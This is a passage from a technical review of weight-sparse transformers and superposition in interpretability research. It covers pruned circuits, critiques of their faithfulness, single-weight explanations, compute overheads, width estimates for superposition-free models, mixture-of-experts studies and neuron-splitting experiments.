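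### Twenty tasks and their circuits

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks that each require a model to choose between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it must choose ".add" or "+=" to follow a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They gave every neuron, attention channel, and read or write of a residual channel an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts on as possible. They fixed each switched-off part at its average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They then counted the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining parts.

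The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Switching off only a task's circuit sharply reduced performance on that task.

The researchers also compared the losses on individual tokens. The losses of sparse and dense models correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds, so the same tokens were difficult for both kinds. Generated Python code probably contains few rare facts, though, so this comparison provides little evidence about rare knowledge.

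Sparsity and width affected the results differently:

- With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider gave smaller circuits and a lower loss.

The second result has a simple explanation. Doubling the width spreads the same number of nonzero weights over twice as many neurons, so each neuron has half as many. The model also becomes more expressive, because the positions of the nonzero weights carry information. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible positions, which adds about two bits per nonzero weight.

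Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. If 1 in 1,000 parameters is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero parameters has 20 billion in total.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of those that match best.

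The circuit works in two steps:

1. When the model reads the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. The query is roughly constant, so the head always looks for an opening quote. It copies the positive or negative value to the current token, and the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

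The second channel could count as one signed feature or as two features in an antipodal pair. No string opens with both kinds of quote, so sharing the channel causes no interference.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also checked these neurons and channels on ordinary training data, where some but not all kept the same meaning.

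Understanding another circuit made it possible to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a shorter flat one. Such lists did mislead the full model, as well as dense models of similar capability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the model does, and that dense models may use a similar method.

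### Circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on models trained on simple English stories. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. But several tests showed that pruning can produce misleading circuits.

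In one test, the pruned model had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of the sensible "he" and "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version. Nothing in training would have taught the model the nonsense task, so pruning must have built the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

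Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matches the first. Drori pruned on examples where the two people had different genders, so picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name also worked. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned models from the 77 successful runs gave it a probability near zero because they relied only on this shortcut.

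Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it led to circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which is little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The 16-fold figure therefore needs checking with a more faithful method. One reader of the post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on a combination of switched-off nodes that happens to help it.

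### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) studied when each nonzero weight matters, without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. For example, a function might test whether the current token is "import" or "from".

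To score a function, they restored the weight only on tokens where the function predicted it mattered, and then only on tokens where the function predicted it didn't. A description counts as good if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The description also has to apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes descriptions that are nearly always true. The strictest test repeated the scoring on ten samples of new text.

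| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori, simple stories, sparse | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori, simple stories, dense | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | none | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large and remained when each of four language models wrote the functions, although the pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points. The dense story model has the same architecture as the sparse one but a different loss, so the study does not compare equally capable models.

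Most nonzero weights failed even in the best model. Some of these may have clear roles that the method can't express, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't detect, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the description covers when it matters but not what it computes.

One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. Each of its nine input weights has its own description, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Whether the neuron represents one feature or several depends on how finely the concept is divided, as it does when a latent in a small autoencoder splits into several in a larger one.

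### The mixing that survives

The circuits Gao and colleagues found are not fully monosemantic, especially for the harder tasks. Concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest two explanations.

A model may do better with a little superposition across small groups of nodes than with none. If so, the compression argument would still apply to models that use only one in every 1,000 possible weights, and some superposition would remain in any efficient model.

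The other is that the models are still too narrow. They have thousands of channels, while typical sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. If each layer has four MLP neurons per channel, as in GPT-2, an eight-layer model with 2,048 channels has about 65,000 neurons, and few of them can write to a channel of their own.

Training progressively wider models with the same number of nonzero weights could help separate the two explanations. If mixing kept falling towards zero, too little width would be its likely cause, and if it levelled off, some sharing would probably be useful. Circuits did shrink as width increased, but circuit size does not measure mixing. The researchers add that weight sparsity may not be enough on its own, and that using only some of the weights on each input might also help.

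### Where the compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. Much of the extra compute presumably goes into multiplying by zero. If the software treats the weight matrices as dense, a model with 400 million possible weights needs 400 million multiplications per token, even when only 400,000 of those weights are nonzero.

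Skipping the zeros is difficult on current hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. From that ratio alone, skipping the zeros on the slower units should be faster once fewer than about 1 weight in 16 is nonzero. The researchers found that it was faster only below 1 in 100, presumably because fetching scattered values takes extra time. Nvidia's chips also support a regular pattern with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed.

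The researchers think some of this extra compute is unavoidable. Even a chip built for sparse models would need wiring to carry each weight separately to the right place, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in operations per second, and that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

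Training a weight-sparse model requires computation that running it does not. The forward pass needs only the nonzero weights, but choosing which weights to keep requires computing an update for every weight, including those at zero. In the example above, the optimiser computes 400 million updates to choose the 400,000 weights to keep. Sparse activations make it easier to save computation during training, because a neuron that doesn't fire contributes nothing to the update of its weights. Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips the computation for inactive neurons during training as well as when running the model.

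Gao and colleagues regard the other training costs as engineering problems:

- Choosing which weights to keep doesn't have to be exact at every step. They suggest approximating the choice or spreading it over many steps.
- The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Early attempts to discard most of these averages hurt training, but other optimisers need less memory.
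- Training starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, so its early stages can't benefit from sparsity. Faster schedules reached a similar final loss.
- Many neurons die during training and waste compute. Better ways of restarting them could help.

The paper doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes to the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. Solving the engineering problems would reduce the compute needed, but by an unknown amount.

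### Cheaper and larger versions

Follow-up work has reduced the compute overhead only modestly. Drori's training code ran about three times as fast as the original in his tests, a small gain against an overhead of 100 times or more. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists scaling and compute as the method's main obstacles.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the method to a model with about 416 million parameters that predicts steps in formal mathematical proofs. Its sparsest version sets 90% of the weights to zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero. Gao and colleagues had difficulty in that range, but the constraint here is much milder, since each MLP neuron keeps around 400 connections instead of four.

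Other kinds of sparsity take less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and removes most of the links through which tokens attend to one another. Keeping about 0.4% of the links preserved the original loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the method simplifies how information moves between tokens and does not require features to have separate directions.

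The main activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, which needs more width to make up for its sparsity, also had small circuits. In 14 of 15 test prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction, with a median of 12. However, each of these circuits accounts for a single prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues have to work across a whole task.

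Gao and colleagues also propose using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations at every layer. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. To save compute, they suggest training such sparse models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as examples of deception. The dense model would keep its superposition, and the sparse one would help explain part of what it does.

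## How much width and compute a superposition-free model would need

The 100- to 1,000-fold overhead that Gao and colleagues estimated applies to one training method and covers only compute. A model without superposition would also need more neurons and, in most designs, more stored weights. Compute, neurons and weights don't rise together, so each needs a separate estimate.

### Four separate costs

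- **Neurons.** How wide the layers are.
- **Total parameters.** Every possible weight, including the zeros. A training method that computes an update for every weight pays for all of them.
- **Nonzero parameters.** The weights that a finished model has to store.
- **Arithmetic per input.** The multiplications needed to process one token.

In an ordinary dense model, the last three are roughly the same number. In a sparse model they come apart.

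A weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² weights. If both layers become k times as wide, the matrix has k²n² weights. Making every layer 100 times as wide therefore multiplies the weights by 10,000. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the number of nonzero weights grows by a factor of 10. An 8-billion-parameter model would grow to 80 trillion weights, 80 billion of them nonzero. To keep the nonzero weights at 8 billion, the density would have to fall to 1 in 10,000.

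The table shows how several designs with 100 times as many neurons multiply the other three costs.

| Design | Total parameters | Nonzero parameters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer wider, dense | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every layer wider, 1 in 1,000 nonzero, zeros multiplied | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Every layer wider, 1 in 1,000 nonzero, zeros skipped | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Only MLP layers wider, dense | 100 | 100 | 100 |
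| 100 blocks of MLP neurons, one used per token | 100 | 100 | about 1 |

Two of the designs widen only the MLP layers, so their multiples apply to those layers alone. These designs need less compute because they don't widen the residual stream, which therefore keeps its superposition.

At a fixed density, neurons become harder to interpret as a model widens, because each has more connections. A density of 1 in 1,000 left each MLP neuron in Gao and colleagues' models with about four connections. In a model 100 times as wide as a 4,096-dimensional one, the same density would leave each neuron with about 800.

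### Width from the limit on computed features

The number of neurons a superposition-free model needs depends on how many features it has, and there is no agreed way to count them. One approach is to find an upper limit on how many features a layer could compute. Adler and Shavit proved that, for families of tasks such as arbitrary lists of ANDs, a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

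For n = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, the limit of n²/log₂n is about 1.4 million features, ignoring constants. With one neuron per feature, the layer would need 1.4 million neurons, about 341 times the original 4,096. This multiple is n/log₂n, so it grows with the width of the layer, from about 100 at 1,024 neurons to about 1,200 at 16,384.

A layer consisting of a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits. Recording an arbitrary order of m′ features takes log₂(m′!) bits, so the matrix has room for about 12 million features, or 3,000 per neuron. With one-bit weights, it would have room for about 0.9 million, or 220 per neuron.

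A dense matrix between two layers of 1.4 million neurons would have about 2 trillion weights, 117,000 times as many as the original matrix's 16.8 million. But the number of nonzero weights could fall. An AND of two inputs needs two input weights, so 1.4 million ANDs need 2.8 million. If each feature used 12 inputs, the larger matrix would have as many nonzero weights as the original. About 1 in 117,000 of its weights would then be nonzero, far sparser than anything Gao and colleagues trained.

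This estimate assumes that the layer computes as many features as the theory allows. A trained layer may compute far fewer, in which case 341 is much too high.

### Width from the scaling law

Liu and colleagues' scaling rules allow a different estimate, based on the loss. When feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α of 1.2 or 1.5, the part of the loss that depends on width m falls as 1/m with strong superposition and as 1/m^(α−1) without it.

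Making a model with superposition 10 times as wide therefore cuts this part of the loss by 90%. With the exponents fitted to real language models, 0.91 and 0.88, the cut would be about 87%.

The rule for models without superposition assumes infinitely many features. With only n features, the loss is proportional to m^(1−α) − n^(1−α). When α is close to 1, the second term is large, because rare features make up much of the total frequency. The table compares the case of infinitely many features with that of 1,000 features per dimension at the starting width.

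| α | Features | Fall in loss at 10 times the width, no superposition | Width multiple for a 90% fall, no superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Endless | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 per dimension | 49% | 271 |
| 1.5 | Endless | 68% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 per dimension | 71% | 61 |

The figure of 100,000 therefore comes mostly from assuming an endless list of features. With 1,000 features per dimension, a model without superposition has to widen 61 to 271 times to match what an ordinary model gains from widening 10 times, so it ends up 6 to 27 times as wide as the ordinary model. At an α of 1, close to the value for tokens, it ends up 50 times as wide.

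These multiples assume the two models start with equal loss. In the toy networks, more superposition meant lower loss at the same width, so the true gap would be larger. The rules also don't account for computation. Liu and colleagues expect language models above about 70 billion parameters to be limited more by the processing in their layers, because developers have mostly scaled them by adding depth.

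### Width from dictionaries and vocabularies

A third estimate uses the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder as the number of features. The largest one that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 98,304 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or 128 latents per dimension. If each latent needed its own dimension, the stream would have to be 128 times as wide, and a dense model would need about 16,000 times as many weights.

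The ratio is neither a floor nor a ceiling, because large autoencoders can both miss features and count combinations of them as extra ones.

The ratio of features to dimensions could be much higher in larger models. Adler and Shavit, citing *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and 100 million features would hold about 24,000 features per dimension. Giving each feature its own dimension in a dense model would take about 600 million times as many weights, so a superposition-free version would be conceivable only if it were extremely sparse.

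The vocabulary size gives a lower bound on width that doesn't depend on autoencoders. If each token's row in the output head of Llama 3 8B must be at right angles to the others, the residual stream needs to be at least 31 times its current width, and a dense model would need nearly 1,000 times as many weights. Gao and colleagues avoided this expansion by using a small vocabulary. Someone who doesn't count tokens as features could reject the right-angle requirement, since the model only has to rank the right token first.

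### Arithmetic instead of neurons

Elhage and colleagues argue that models are constrained by arithmetic rather than by the number of neurons. If neurons were the constraint, these widths would make a competitive superposition-free model hopeless. But in the ideal model they consider, which does arithmetic only for the neurons that fire, having features share neurons saves almost no arithmetic.

Suppose one neuron serves ten features, each active independently on 1 input in 1,000. Over 100,000 inputs it fires about 996 times, while ten dedicated neurons would fire 1,000 times in total. The totals differ because two or more features are occasionally active on the same input, and the shared neuron then mixes them up. Splitting the neuron into ten therefore removes the interference and adds almost no arithmetic.

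When a network spreads each feature over several neurons, giving each feature its own neuron reduces the arithmetic. In the hand-built network that recognises athletes, three neurons fire for each athlete, but only one would fire if each athlete had a dedicated neuron.

Elhage and colleagues also compared kinds of superposition by how much they lower the loss each time a neuron fires. Their preliminary results suggested that superposition is not the best by this measure, although it becomes as good as dedicated neurons in the limit. The antipodal pair from the two-feature example already matches dedicated neurons, because its neuron is nonzero only when exactly one feature is active, and it is then always right.

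They call the ideal "likely too optimistic". One difficulty is that a network usually has to compute a neuron's input to find out whether the neuron fires. The sparse model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on children's stories, with at most eight of 8,192 neurons active per layer and a stream of 256 dimensions, shows the size of this cost:

- Computing the inputs of all 8,192 neurons takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token.
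- Writing the eight surviving outputs takes about 2,000.
- The dense layer with the same loss has 1,024 neurons and needs about 520,000 multiplications for reading and writing together.

The sparse layer does four times as much arithmetic as the dense one. Computing only the eight neurons that fire would take about 4,100 multiplications, 128 times fewer than the dense layer, but that would require knowing in advance which eight they are.

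### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model addresses this difficulty by choosing which blocks of neurons to compute before computing them. Each layer has many blocks, called experts, and a small router scores them and sends each token to a few. The model can then skip neurons for German text when it processes French text. If a layer has k experts, each the size of an ordinary layer, and runs one per token, it has k times as many neurons as an ordinary layer for about the same arithmetic.

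Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. Superposition takes advantage of the fact that features are rarely active while neurons run on every input, and routing does the same. They suggested that this might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not proved more capable. That explanation looks weak now, since *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) lists Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini among the leading models that use the design.

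Chaudhari and colleagues tested the prediction in Elhage and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder. They split its hidden layer into experts, each with its own weights and biases, and added a learned router. In one comparison, a dense network had 20 hidden dimensions for 100 equally important features. The other networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell to about one as the number of experts grew. The measure may exaggerate this trend. As defined, it averages over the experts with weights that add up to 1, then divides by the number of active experts, which lowers the scores of the networks with two or five active experts even if their superposition is unchanged. The network with four experts activates only one, so the division doesn't affect its score, but it still had fewer features per dimension than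 the dense network.

In a second example, routing reduced overlap but did not remove it. A six-dimensional dense network represented 10 of 20 features, while three two-dimensional experts together represented 8. Features in different experts cannot interfere, but some features in the same expert did.

The dense network had lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This fits the compression argument, because both designs had the same number of hidden dimensions. But the comparison doesn't test the claim about arithmetic, because a routed network does less arithmetic. The dense network needs 4,000 multiplications per input by a simple count, and the network with four experts needs 1,400, including 400 for its router. With 20 experts, five of them active, the total rises to 3,000, because scoring the experts takes 2,000.

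In another set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of active parameters fixed while adding experts, and the average loss fell. This setup is closer to the comparison Elhage and colleagues had in mind. However, these networks had only two or three features, and their results varied more across settings. The sharp boundaries between shared and dedicated features also disappeared once there was more than one expert. Elhage and colleagues had taken such boundaries as a sign that superposition can be avoided completely.

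Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture-of-experts network without superposition, which has one expert for every combination of features that can be active together and a router that picks the matching one. With 100 features and at most five active, it needs about 75 million experts. With 1,000 features and ten active, it needs about 3 × 10²³. The chosen expert does very little arithmetic, but the router still has to find that expert.

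Trained experts separated features much less cleanly. In networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap. When the router initially assigned each expert a separate set of features, the number fell to 335.

For language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports from probing experiments that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense ones. It describes this as an association with sparse routing and proposes the whole expert as a unit of interpretation. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that, in every layer it examined, more than half of about a million autoencoder latents were each dominated by a single expert. That suggests experts specialise, but not that each of their neurons does. If a layer had 100 experts, half a million latents would average about 5,000 per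 expert.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) goes further and designs the experts to be easy to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues describe its experts as wide layers of ReLU neurons. Its router favours experts with more interpretable activations, not only those that perform best.

All these designs let a model have many MLP neurons with less compute. But the experts still read from and write to one residual stream, so routing does not reduce the crowding of features there.

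### More neurons with the same number of weights

A superposition-free model looks most competitive when size is measured in nonzero parameters, because in theory sharing neurons saves few of them. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons improves a network's performance.

1. They trained a small dense network until it had nearly converged.
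2. They split each neuron into two or four copies and divided its input weights among them, so that no two copies read the same input.
3. They copied the output weights, then removed the smallest weights in the network until the nonzero count was back to its original value.
4. They trained the split network and the original for the same additional time.

One task was to compute a logical formula with eight clauses of four inputs each, which is true if all four inputs of any clause are on. A dense network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron into two, with the inputs of each clause kept together, raised accuracy to 99.4%. Splitting the neurons at random raised it to 88.7%.

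Kong and colleagues calculate that random splits of this kind should cut the number of clause pairs that share a neuron about 128-fold. They also derive a condition for every clause to keep at least one neuron that reads all four of its inputs. For a 99% guarantee, the condition requires about 53 neurons. The network had eight, so a random split would leave about three of the eight clauses without such a neuron. This may explain why random splitting did worse than splitting by clause.

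The advantage of informed splitting nearly disappeared on images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The networks received the photographs as vectors from CLIP, a trained image model. Kong and colleagues made the informed split by grouping inputs whose weights looked related.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split by related inputs | Split at random |
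|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |

Random splits did not always perform as well as informed ones. When Kong and colleagues trained the image-processing layers together with an eight-neuron classifier that read 512 inputs, the informed split reached 42.3% accuracy, the random split 14.9%, and the dense network 1%, which is chance.

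Kong and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from fewer collisions between features, even when features are not precisely assigned. Their accuracy figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation: a layer of four neurons can pass on only four numbers, and splitting the neurons lets it pass on more, whatever features they carry.

One control, with the same number of neurons and weights, let the copies read overlapping inputs. With eight neurons on CIFAR-100, it reached 64.8%, against 65.8% for the proper split and 57.8% for the dense network, so most of the gain did not require separating the inputs. With 32 or more neurons, the control did slightly worse than the dense network, while the proper split stayed slightly ahead.

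The direct measurements of interference call for similar caution. With eight clauses, the average similarity between the neurons' input weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after splitting at random. If two neurons each keep a random half of their inputs, their similarity should halve anyway, to about 0.15. The drop therefore gives little evidence that training separated the features.

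The gains from splitting neurons shrink as the network grows, from 18 percentage points at four neurons to almost nothing at 128, but they shrink less if the task grows too. With 25 neurons, random splitting added about 0.2 points on 40 classes and 0.9 on 100. A network with 32 neurons split four ways matched a dense one with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

Splitting adds little other overhead at this scale. Storing which copy each weight belongs to takes one bit per weight for two copies and two bits for four. The regular two-in-four pattern that Nvidia's chips support did almost as well as an irregular one, scoring 61.7% against 61.9%.

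Kong and colleagues found that adding neurons can improve a narrow network without increasing its number of nonzero parameters. But they tested no transformers and expanded their networks at most fourfold, so their results don't show that a network a hundred times as wide would keep its accuracy with the same number of nonzero parameters.

### The estimates side by side

The multiples in the table are relative to an ordinary model of similar ability. If an estimate comes from a limit on capacity, its multiple is relative to the same layer instead.

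| Resource | Multiple | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer of 4,096 | About 340, or 220 to 3,000 with constants | Limit on computed features | Assumes the layer computes as much as theory allows |
| Layer width | 6 to 50 | Scaling rules, 1,000 features per dimension | Toy model; assumed feature count and equal starting loss |
| Residual stream width, GPT-2 Small | 128 | Largest dictionary tested | Dictionary size is not a feature count |
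| Residual stream width, Llama 3 8B | At least 31 | One dimension per token in the vocabulary | Tokens may not count as features |
| MLP neurons | 8 | Sparse model of children's stories | Simple text; the stream stays crowded |
| Total parameters | Square of the width multiple, such as 16,000 for 128 | Size of a weight matrix | Applies only if every layer widens |
| Nonzero parameters | About 1 | Theory of ANDs; splitting experiments | Small networks, widened at most fourfold |
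| Arithmetic, ideal | About 1 or less | Only neurons that fire cost anything | The model must know which neurons will fire |
| Arithmetic, current weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 | Language models trained on Python code | Some mixing survives; includes engineering waste |
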